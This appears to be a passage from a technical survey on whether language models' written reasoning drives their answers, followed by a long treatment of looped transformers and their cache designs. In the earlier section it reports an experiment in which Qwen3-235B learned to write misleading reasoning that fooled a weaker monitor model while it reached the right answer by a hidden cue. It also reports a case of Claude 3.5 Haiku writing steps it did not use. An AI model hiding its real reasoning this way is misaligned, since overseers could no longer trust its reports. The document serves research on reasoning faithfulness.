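Researchers also change the written reasoning and measure the effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. Cutting the reasoning short or removing steps, as Lanham and colleagues did, tests whether the model needs the text. Inserting an error tests whether the model follows a written step even when the step is wrong.

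von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edits to the reasoning of nine open models trained to reason at length. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the test used only problems that all of them could solve. The researchers stopped a correct chain of thought at one of five points, edited it, and let the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

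Most edits changed only the latest step. They included adding a wrong step, inserting an invented mathematical fact, scattering random characters through the step, and replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

The models may still have needed the text, since the problem and all the earlier steps were still there and the models could write as much as they liked afterwards. Irrelevant or misleading insertions made the chain of thought more than 200% longer in some cases. The models apparently recovered by writing more, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

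By contrast, when an outside model paraphrased all the reasoning up to the chosen point while keeping its content, the rest of the reasoning became shorter and accuracy fell. The paraphrases had removed many expressions of doubt, and von Recum and colleagues think the models rely on these to start checking their work. The wording of a chain of thought can therefore affect the answer even when the wording contributes no intermediate result.

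Baherwani and colleagues found a purer example of text that works only as a cue. They trained Qwen3-235B to write reasoning about two school-level maths problems, graded it on the second, and penalized it for mentioning the second problem in its reasoning about the first. The model solved the second problem 96.5% of the time. Removing the reasoning about the first problem lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing that reasoning with a single random token left accuracy at 96.5%. In a related experiment with a different reward, removing the reasoning about the second problem reduced accuracy.

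### When the text only accompanies the answer

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the most direct evidence for this comes from hidden states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decodes such answers before the chain of thought begins, then changes them by steering the hidden states. If an answer is already present and changing it changes the model's final answer, the final answer can't come only from the written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues cite a related finding by Boppana and colleagues, who could decode the final answer from hidden states long before a reader could infer it from the chain of thought.

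*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes a case from Lindsey and colleagues' work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received a suggested answer and wrote plausible steps leading to it. The attribution graph showed that the model hadn't used those steps to produce the answer.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal features that are active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Features common to both accounted for nearly all the measured effect on the answer, and features active only during written reasoning added almost nothing. This suggests that written reasoning uses much the same internal mechanisms as a direct answer. The text could still help, because a model could use the same features again at each new position, with the written results as inputs.

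The *Cuckoo's Nest* review reports that a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when problems need more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. Larger models without such training often answer without relying on their written reasoning, presumably because they can solve more of the problems in a single pass. If a model ignores its reasoning on an easy question, that is therefore poor evidence that it would do the same on a hard question.

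Written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model uses it to compute the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes whether a chain of thought plays a causal role from whether it is complete, and accepts that an incomplete account can still be informative. Baherwani and colleagues produced a more troubling case by rewarding Qwen3-235B for correct answers that a weaker model couldn't recover from Qwen's reasoning. Qwen learned to write the right answer early, add a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning towards a wrong conclusion. It then used that word as a cue to return to the first answer, while the weaker model followed the text to the wrong one.

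## Looped transformers: running the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it outputs the next token, which adds depth without adding parameters or generating intermediate tokens.

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws et al., 2018) replaced the stack of different layers with one layer that runs repeatedly. Standard transformers failed at tasks as simple as copying strings longer than those in the training data, and recurrent networks did better. The Universal Transformer beat standard transformers on many algorithmic and language tasks, and improved English–German translation by 0.9 points on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. Looped language models with billions of parameters did not appear until 2025.

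### A looped forward pass, step by step

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has eight layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide them into two opening layers (the prelude $P$), a core block of four layers ($F$) and two closing layers (the coda $C$). For input tokens $x$ and $R$ loops, the model computes

$$e = P(x)$$

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

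$$s_r = F(e, s_{r-1}) \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, R$$

$$p = C(s_R)$$

In the earlier example, "My grandma makes the best apple", the prelude turns the six tokens into six vectors $e$ of 5,280 numbers each. Six more vectors of the same length, filled with random numbers, form the starting state $s_0$. In each loop, a learned matrix merges the vector from $e$ and the vector from the current state at each position into one, and the four core layers process the result with ordinary attention and feed-forward blocks. Their output is the state for the next loop. After the last loop, the coda turns the state into next-token probabilities $p$.

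The effective depth is the number of layers that a token passes through, counting repeats:

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{opening}} + R \times L_{\text{block}} + L_{\text{closing}}$$

With 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers give a depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that many looped models have no separate opening or closing layers, so their depth is the number of layers times the number of loops.

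Huginn's core receives $e$ again in every loop, a technique called input injection. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in small steps and needs the problem's data at each step. Without injection, the state would have to carry everything relevant from the prompt through all the loops. The random starting state pushes the model to settle on the same result wherever it starts.

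Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested these choices separately in models with 730 million parameters. Adding injection to a looped middle block raised accuracy by 6.6 points on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and by 4 to 5 points on two programming tests, but lowered it by 2.5 and 3.6 points on two sets of maths problems. The random starting state did not consistently help.

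### What looping changes in the grid

Unrolling the loops gives a taller version of the grid of positions and layers. Huginn with 32 loops has 132 rows above the embeddings, and each group of four looped rows (3 to 6, 7 to 10 and so on) uses the same weights. At each position, the block's last layer passes its output back to the first, which can then work on results the last layer has just produced, even though the model hasn't output them as tokens.

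Running the stack twice would be enough for the four-layer model that got as far as e in the chain of variables. In the second loop, layer 1 could compute f and layer 2 could compute g.

Looping doesn't lift the restriction on what a position can read from earlier ones. Standard implementations keep a separate set of keys and values for every loop, so, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, the cache grows with the number of loops. In loop 5 at "apple", the first core layer reads what "grandma" had computed by the end of loop 4. If a result appears at "grandma" late in loop 5, only higher layers of loop 5 and later loops can read it at "apple", even if the model had already finished the whole column for "grandma". The state after the last loop still reaches the next position only through the sampled token.

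Looping therefore lets a model take more steps without writing them out, but the number of steps is still limited. In return for this limit, training stays parallel across the text, because the program can still compute each of Huginn's 132 rows for all positions at once.

### Huginn, Ouro and Loopie

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics and an average of 32 loops. More loops improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 57% with four loops, 66% with eight, 68% with 16 and 70% with 32. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the useful number of loops depended on the prompt. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50.

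A comparison model had the same number of parameters and the same training data as Huginn but ran the core block only once. It used far less compute, since it ran eight layers instead of 132. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and Huginn solved 9.0%, both with written reasoning. After all 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8% with 32 loops and none with a single loop.

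*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a model from ByteDance and several universities that loops its whole stack of layers four times. The team trained two sizes on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, against 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, a non-looped model with nearly three times as many parameters. It did worse than Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, scoring 67.4% against 73.2%. Part of Ouro's lead in mathematics may come from its training data, which included a lot of mathematics and many worked solutions.

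Ouro also does about four times as much computation per token as its parameter count suggests. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that a fair rival for the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro would have about 10.4 billion parameters, and that Huginn's would have 112 billion. (Geiping and colleagues put Huginn's training compute closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, because more than half of its parameters run only once.)

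Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to win such a comparison. The larger version has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and loops twice. Loopie repeats each layer before moving on to the next, so a three-layer version would run layers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas a three-layer Ouro would run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In a smaller Loopie, this order was slightly worse than the usual one at first but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Its drawback is that the output of a late layer never goes back into an early one, so the model can't use an intermediate result from a late layer to look up a fact stored only in its lower layers.

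| Model | Stored layers | Order | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | 8 | 2 once, 4 looped 32 times, 2 once | 132 |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 24 | whole stack, 4 times | 96 |
| Ouro, 2.6B | 48 | whole stack, 4 times | 192 |
| Loopie, 20B | 27 | each layer twice in a row | 54 |
| Nanbeige4.2, 3B | 22 | whole stack, twice | 44 |

Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, as a simple example of the design. Its developers found that a third loop improved the model a little but slowed training and made it less stable. Raschka also thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is highly likely to use looping, although OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

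Much smaller looped networks solve puzzles instead of writing text. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) compares several with 7 million parameters each. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 75% of a set of very hard Sudokus, and the newer InfiLoop solved 97.9%.

### Deciding when to stop

A model that loops a fixed number of times uses as much computation on an easy word as on a difficult one. The Universal Transformer could stop earlier at some positions. After each step, a small trained function gave each position a halting probability, and the model stopped processing a position once the sum of its probabilities passed a threshold. Later designs often dropped this rule. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes the developers of PonderNet, a successor, who found the rule unstable and very sensitive to the setting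 that balances accuracy against computation.

Huginn can stop looping early without being trained to do so. Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after successive loops and stopped once the probabilities barely changed (a KL divergence below 0.0005). With this rule, the model used an average of 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. Its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56.

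In Ouro, a trained exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping after loop $t$, if the model hasn't stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities are 10%, 46% and 73%. With a threshold of 50%, the model uses its prediction from the third loop. Raschka notes that the released code runs all four loops before choosing which prediction to use, so the gate saves no computation.

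Variable depth also makes later training harder. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but saw no significant gain. They partly blame the fast text-generation programs, which are designed for models where every token takes the same path. Training with a fixed four loops ran normally but didn't improve the model either.

### Training through many loops

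Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through every layer the model has run to calculate how each weight should change. It needs the intermediate results of those layers, so its memory use grows with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues limited this memory use by going back through only the last eight loops, which is called truncated backpropagation. The opening layers still learned from every training step because their output feeds into each loop.

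They also varied the number of loops at random, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. For each small batch of texts, the program drew

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar{R} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad R \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

with $\bar{R} = 32$ and $\sigma = 1/2$. Most draws were below the average, with an occasional much larger one. All processors used the same number in each step, because otherwise some would have had to wait for the one with the most loops.

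*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) instead drew a separate number of loops for each text. In a test on a model with 140 million parameters, this hardly changed the loss at eight loops but reduced it from 8.99 to 3.38 at a single loop.

Huginn learns only from the prediction after its last loop. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and its training combines their losses. At each position, the program minimizes

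$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\, \ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss of the prediction after loop $t$, $p_t$ is the probability that the gate stops there, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Without the entropy term, the gate would favour the last loop because its predictions are usually best. The last loop would then receive most of the training and improve further, until the gate never stopped early. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only if another loop lowered the loss noticeably.

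Training the early predictions can also improve the final one. Le and colleagues report that, in a two-loop version of Google's Gemma, raising the weight of the first loop's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 increased average accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% after the first loop and from 52.4% to 52.6% after the second. A weight of 0.30 improved the first loop further, to 48.5%, but lowered the second to 52.2%.

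### Why training becomes unstable

Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, each loop made the hidden states at different positions more alike, until the model made almost the same prediction at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops gave no better predictions than one. The third run succeeded after Geiping and colleagues added more normalization and made the training steps much smaller. All these versions had worked about equally well in small models, so the problems appeared only at full scale.

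Ouro began training with eight loops, but its loss repeatedly jumped. Zhu and colleagues suspect that small disturbances grew as they passed back through the loops, and they cut the number of loops to four.

Prairie and colleagues traced one kind of failure to the way models combine the old state with the input. They write a loop as

$$h_{r+1} = A h_r + B e + N(h_r, e)$$

where the matrix $A$ controls how much of the old state the model keeps, $B$ adds the injected input, and $N$ stands for everything the transformer layers contribute. If $A$ stretches some direction of the state by 10% in each loop, the state becomes about 21 times as long in that direction after 32 loops. If $A$ shrinks it by 10%, only about 3% remains. This calculation ignores $N$, but it matched what happened in training: the runs that failed had learned a matrix that stretched the state, while the successful ones hadn't.

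In Prairie and colleagues' model, Parcae, $A$ multiplies each entry of the state by its own learned factor, which a formula keeps between 0 and 1. In one test, Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates, while a Huginn-style model did so only at the lowest, or at the two lowest with extra normalization. Parcae's perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, was up to 6.3% lower than that of earlier looped models.

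### More loops than in training

Nothing in the architecture prevents a user from running a looped model for longer than its developers did in training. For language models this rarely helps. Prairie and colleagues trained models with an average of 2 to 12 loops and found that extra loops stopped helping near the average. The loss after $T$ loops closely followed

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

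where $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is a floor that depends on the training, and $Z$ and $z$ are constants. InfiLoop, by contrast, solved 90.9% of the hard Sudokus after 1,872 layers, and its developers tested it with up to 24,960. A puzzle solver may be able to keep correcting the same grid, while a language model soon has little left to improve in its guess at the next word.

Accuracy can also fall when a model runs more loops than it was trained with. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, gave the larger Ouro model yes-or-no problems about logic circuits. The model solved 53% with one loop, 64% with the four loops used in training, and 58% with 32.

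Ouro normalizes its state after each loop. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step from the trained model, accuracy fell to zero within four loops because the model no longer gave either of the two permitted answers. The state at most doubled in length, so runaway growth wasn't the cause. Small models trained without the normalization from the start did as well as those trained with it at the number of loops used in training, and better when run for more loops. They conclude that the loop has to work the same way in use as in training, and that this matters more than the normalization itself.

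Running fewer loops can cause similar problems if a model has trained with only one fixed number. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) trains each model on both its full number of loops and a random smaller number, and penalizes differences between the two final states. It also gives each loop its progress through the run and its step size as inputs. Geiping and colleagues had tried giving Huginn's core the loop number as an input, but this made the model worse at running more loops than in training.

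### Is another loop worth another layer?

A loop through a block of four layers costs about as much computation as four new layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured whether it improves predictions as much. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. All had 20 effective layers, so a model with more loops had fewer layers in its block and fewer parameters. They then fitted the loss with

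$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + R^{\varphi} N_{\text{loop}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses once, $N_{\text{loop}}$ is the number in the looped block, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters except $R$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much looping helps. A block run four times would be as good as four different blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the extra loops would add nothing if it were 0.

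The estimated exponent was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53). Looping through a block four times is therefore equivalent to having $4^{0.46}$, or about 1.9, different blocks, but takes as much computation as four. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. In a larger test with about 20 times the computation, the looped model still did worse by a similar margin.

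The exponent also depends on the design and the training method. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, apparently because the early loops received too little training signal. The loss still fell because the saved computation was used to train on more tokens. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel residual streams from loop to loop, raised the exponent to 0.65. Two-loop models with hyperconnections matched or beat ordinary models at some budgets.

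Parcae's results look more favourable because Prairie and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed. A developer with limited memory for weights can use extra computation for more training text or more loops. For models of 140 and 370 million parameters, the best choice was to increase both. The best number of loops grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the compute budget, and the best number of tokens as the 0.78 power, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. Models without loops scored better on a set of language tasks at the smallest budgets, but at the largest, looping raised the 140-million-parameter model's score from 15.0 to 16.2.

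Gao and colleagues found that Loopie outperformed a non-looped model given the same training time. This seems to contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, but Loopie did about 42% more layer computation per token. The non-looped model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Loopie had the better average on eight benchmarks after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the test ended at 800 billion. It could do the extra computation in the same time because it stored only 27 layers instead of 48, which freed memory for larger batches that used the hardware more efficiently. The advantage is real for a developer with similar hardware, but it doesn't show that a repeated layer is worth as much as a new one.

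Gao and colleagues' comparison of loop counts also suggests that the benefit of adding loops shrinks quickly. They found the largest marginal gain at two loops, so they stopped there.

### Reasoning and recall

Looping might help reasoning more than these averages indicate. A model can use the same operation in many steps of a calculation, but each fact it stores needs its own space in the weights, and looping adds no weights. Zhu and colleagues found in controlled experiments that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at tasks that required combining facts.

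Huang and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison. They trained a looped model with 28 stored layers and an effective depth of 112, along with ordinary models of 28 and 112 layers, on the same 336 billion tokens. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two ordinary models looping closed:

| Benchmark | 28 layers | Looped to 112 | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
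| GSM8K (school maths) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 81% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 34.4% | 48.3% | 55.9% | 65% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 21.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% | 35% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |

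The two ends of the table fit the explanation well, but the benefit for reasoning depends heavily on how the loop is designed. The model in the table loops only its 12 middle layers. When Huang and colleagues looped all 28 layers four times, as in Ouro, the gain on MATH500 shrank from 20 points to 8. Programming also takes reasoning, but programming scores improved little until they added input injection, which raised the HumanEval+ score to 34.2%.

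In this experiment, a model with 112 different layers still beat the looped model on every benchmark. Le and colleagues cite a case in which looping did better on maths word problems. Saunshi and colleagues compared a model that ran 12 layers twice with one that had 24 different layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored 34.3% on the problems against 29.3%, although its perplexity was worse (7.90 against 7.40). Knowing many facts and phrases helps a model predict ordinary text, so perplexity can understate how much looping helps with calculation.

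Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn science questions with and without a relevant fact in the prompt. Adding the fact raised accuracy from 38.2% to 49.2%, which they took as a sign that Huginn reasons well but has memorized little. But two of the ordinary models they tested gained even more, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Schwethelm and colleagues also looked for the difference. In their models, a loop was worth somewhat more for questions about knowledge and reading comprehension than for predicting text, but still less than a new block. On maths and reasoning tasks, they found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models. Their models were small and trained mostly on general web text, so they may not have been good enough at these tasks for a difference to appear.

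## What looped models store in their caches

A looped model's KV cache normally grows with the number of loops. If the model runs its layers $R$ times and stores every loop's keys and values, the cache takes up

$$2 \times R \times L \times H \times D \times b \ \text{ bytes per token,}$$

which is the earlier formula with an extra factor of $R$. The smaller Ouro model makes four loops through 24 layers, with 16 sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each vector, according to *LoopKV* (2026). At two bytes per number, this comes to 2 × 4 × 24 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 768 KiB per token. Without looping it would be 192 KiB, and Llama-3.1-8B, a far larger model, needs only 128 KiB. A text of 4,096 tokens takes up 3 GiB in Ouro's cache, which is more than the model's 1.4 billion weights take up (about 2.6 GiB).

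*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) points out that a server loads the weights once for all requests, but each request needs its own cache. Looping therefore saves memory on weights but uses more for caches, whose total size grows with the number of requests. So developers try to store fewer sets of keys and values. The sets they keep also determine which results from earlier tokens the first loop at a new token can read.

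### Keeping every loop, or only the first

With the standard separate caches, loop 1 at a new token reads only what loop 1 stored at earlier tokens. Separate caches don't reduce accuracy, since models normally train with them, but they also don't save memory. The longest path through a ten-loop model is ten loops, no matter how long the text is.

Some designs save memory without changing this much. In *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), a model learned during training which entries to reuse, but each loop could choose only from its own entries and those of earlier loops. *Looped Latent Attention* stores one compressed vector for each token and layer and uses it to rebuild approximate keys and values for each loop.

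*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) includes a version that stores keys and values only in the first loop and reuses them in all the others. This shrinks the looped layers' cache by a factor of $R$. At a new token, the later loops therefore read the same first-loop results as the first loop. In the earlier example, the later loops at "apple" can keep processing "apple" itself, but they can't read anything the later loops computed at "grandma".

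The model in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) restores some of this information. It stores first-loop entries for the whole text, and each later loop also keeps its own entries for the last 64 tokens. With five loops and 4,096 tokens, each layer stores 4,096 + 4 × 64 = 4,352 entries instead of 20,480, so the cache is 4.7 times smaller. The model was also more accurate than the looped models with full caches, although the main comparison has only one training run per design.

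### Keeping only the last loop

A program can instead keep only the last loop's entries, which shrinks the cache by the same factor of $R$. Loop 1 at a new token then reads the most processed results for every earlier token.

Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, tried this on existing models. The table gives their results on Core, a combined score for a set of language tasks:

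| Model | Separate caches | Last loop only |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn 3.5B | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Parcae 140M | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Parcae 370M | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| Parcae 770M | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 28.8 | 21.4 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 54.6 | 25.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 59.8 | 26.6 |

Prairie and colleagues attribute the differences to whether a model's hidden states converge. If each loop changes the state less than the one before, the last loop's keys and values are close to those of the earlier loops and can replace them. Training with a random number of loops, as in Huginn and Parcae, encourages convergence because the model has to make good predictions at many depths. To test this explanation, they trained new models of four sizes with either a random or a fixed number of loops. Sharing the last loop's cache raised perplexity by at most 0.02 in the models with random loop counts, and by 1.3 to 3.1 in those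 with fixed counts.

The two larger Parcae models were also trained with random loop counts, but they still failed with a shared cache. Prairie and colleagues traced the failure to the first layer of the first loop. Storing that layer's first-loop entries separately reduced the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity from about 17,000 to its normal 10.8. The error was nearly the same at every token, so subtracting its average worked almost as well. Their method, BeNice!, corrects the error with a short extra training stage and raised shared-cache Core scores by up to 8.35 points.

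Ouro's developers had reported almost no loss from reusing the last loop's cache. But as Le and colleagues explain, the developers did this only for tokens the model generated and kept separate caches for the prompt. That may account for much of the difference in results. Even this milder version can fail on long texts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tried it on OrbitLM, a looped model with 1.86 billion parameters. The KL divergence between its predictions and those from a full cache grew from 0.03 to 3.6 over 4,096 generated tokens.

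*LoopKV* also found that the first loop's entries are the hardest to replace. In a 24-layer model, it compared using the last loop's entries in place of each loop's own with keeping each loop's own entries at only two bits per number. Using the last loop's entries did less damage in 21 layers for loop 3, six for loop 2, and none for loop 1.

### Ten loops and five slots

Huginn can run with a fixed number of cache slots that its loops use in turn. With $k$ slots, loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$, so with 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. For 32 loops, using four slots makes the cache of the looped layers eight times smaller. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, Geiping and colleagues measured scores of 5.86 with four slots, 5.63 with eight and 5.69 with 16, against 5.66 for the normal 32-loop model. The standard errors were about 0.4, so these differences are too small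 to distinguish from noise.

Overwriting also changes what the first loop can read. Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them in the same order. Once the model has finished a token, slot 1 holds that token's entry from loop 6. At the next token, loop 1 reads slot 1 and gets a result that took five loops to compute.

Now suppose that each loop can perform one update in a long chain, like the chain of variables in the four-layer example, and that the model generates nothing but dots:

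| Generated token | Loop 1 reads | Updates stored in slot 1 by loop 6 | Updates finished after loop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no earlier dot | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | loop 6 at token 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | loop 6 at token 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | loop 6 at token 99 | 500 | 505 |

Each token gets only ten loops, but the chain grows by five updates per token. With separate caches, the chain would stop at ten. Dots could add depth here, rather than only width as in a standard transformer, and none of the intermediate values would appear in the text. Geiping and colleagues write that letting early loops read the later loops of previous tokens creates "a computation that is deeper than the current number of recurrence steps".

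The chain lengthens only between tokens that the model processes one after another. When a program reads a prompt, it normally runs loop 1 at all positions before it starts loop 2. Slot 1 still holds loop 1's entries when loop 1 reads it, so the prompt gets no extra depth, however long it is. On a test such as LatentMathBench, which puts a long calculation in the prompt, the model would therefore use this path only if the program read the prompt token by token or in small chunks.

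Small details of an early-stopping rule can also affect whether early loops can read results from later ones. If a token stops after loop 3, it has no loop-5 cache entry for later tokens to read. One remedy in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) copies the loop-3 entry into the empty slots for later loops, which gives early loops no access to later results. Another gives each token a single slot that every loop overwrites, so loop 1 at the next token reads the last loop's result, as in the last-loop-only policy.

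### Designs that train with a shared cache

A looped model that overwrites a single cache slot on each loop may need special training to preserve accuracy. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* introduces MELT, which is designed to use one cache per layer for all loops, so the cache doesn't grow with the number of loops. A learned gate controls how much each loop changes the stored entry. When the model starts a new token, the entries for earlier tokens can include results from their last loops, so even the new token's first loop can read those results.

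Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, change the loop itself. (This is not the team behind Ouro.) In one version of their model, called MoLT-KV, each loop starts again from the token embeddings, and its only access to the previous loop is through attention to earlier positions. In training, the output $z$ at position $t$ in loop $r$ is

$$z_t^{\,r} = F(x_t;\ z_1^{\,r-1}, \dots, z_{t-1}^{\,r-1})$$

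where $x_t$ is the token and $F$ is one pass through all the layers. Every layer, including the lowest, can read the top-layer outputs of the previous loop. Each loop still runs at all positions in parallel, because it needs only outputs that the previous loop has finished.

When the model generates text, the outputs at all earlier positions are already final, so the program can drop the loops and run the layers once per token:

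$$z_t = F(x_t;\ z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

This gives the same result as running very many loops. Position 1 has no earlier outputs to read, so its result stops changing by loop 2. Position 2 depends only on position 1, so its result stops changing by loop 3, and so on. At position 100, one pass gives what would otherwise take 101 loops.

The cache is as small as that of a model without loops, and generation is about as fast. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 64 generation steps, a small MoLT-KV model took 1.01 seconds, compared with 1.98 seconds with two loops per token and 1.00 second for an ordinary model. These timings used two parallel loops to read the prompt. Reading it one token at a time, which also builds the deep chain across the prompt, raised the total to 74 seconds.

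Restarting from the embeddings raises the loss only slightly. After training on 3 billion tokens, MoLT-KV had a loss of 3.302, compared with 3.299 for an ordinary two-loop model and 3.318 for a model without loops. Using the new attention in only every other layer lowered MoLT-KV's loss to 3.291.

### Whether models use the longer path

The paths in a model's wiring limit what it could compute. To use a path from a late loop to an early one, the model would have to store a partial result in the late loop in a form that the early loop can continue from. Looped models are better placed to do this than standard transformers because they use the same matrices to produce the keys and values in every loop. Geiping and colleagues say these shared matrices are why Huginn can read cache entries from different loops without extra training.

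But a model never uses this path during ordinary training, which runs each loop at all positions at once, so loop 1 reads only loop-1 entries. Prairie and colleagues considered training on the token-by-token computation that sharing creates, but judged it infeasible. BeNice! trains the first loop to work with last-loop entries while preserving the model's normal predictions. This training doesn't reward longer chains.

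The experiments so far suggest that the extra depth contributes very little. In the two smaller Parcae models, which tolerate sharing, the final hidden states differed by at most 1.69% on average between shared and separate caches. If those models were doing much additional reasoning through the shared cache, their final states should have changed more.

Mixture-of-Loops provides a more direct comparison, because it trains with a path from the top layer to the bottom. Zhu and colleagues took models trained with two loops and tested them on eight passages of 1,024 tokens. They ran each model both with two loops at every token and with one pass per token from the start, which is equivalent to about a thousand loops by the end of a passage. The loss was 0.0002 higher with one pass per token, even though that computation was much deeper. In a closely related model, the second loop had lowered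 the loss by 0.027. The models evidently benefited from one step of feedback but not from hundreds more.

These models had about 113 million parameters, and most words in ordinary text don't depend on hundreds of sequential steps. The versions in this test also trained with the gradient between loops switched off, so training didn't push earlier positions to compute results for later ones through this path. Neither this test nor MT-Bench used problems that need more steps than the loops allow, and a model trained on such problems with the gradient switched on might behave differently. OrbitLM's growing drift shows that sharing can have large effects over a long text. It isn't evidence of useful computation, because it could reflect the growing proportion of the cache that came from the wrong loop.

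### Why the loop count is not enough

The next table compares the longest paths the wiring allows when a model generates 100 tokens, not counting paths through the tokens themselves. The first four rows assume ten loops per token.

| Policy | What loop 1 at a new token reads | Sets stored per layer | Longest path, in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per loop | loop 1 | 10 | 10 |
| First loop only | loop 1 | 1 | 10 |
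| Five slots in turn | loop 6 | 5 | 505 |
| Last loop only | loop 10 | 1 | 901 |
| Mixture-of-Loops, one pass per token | the final output | 1 | 100 |

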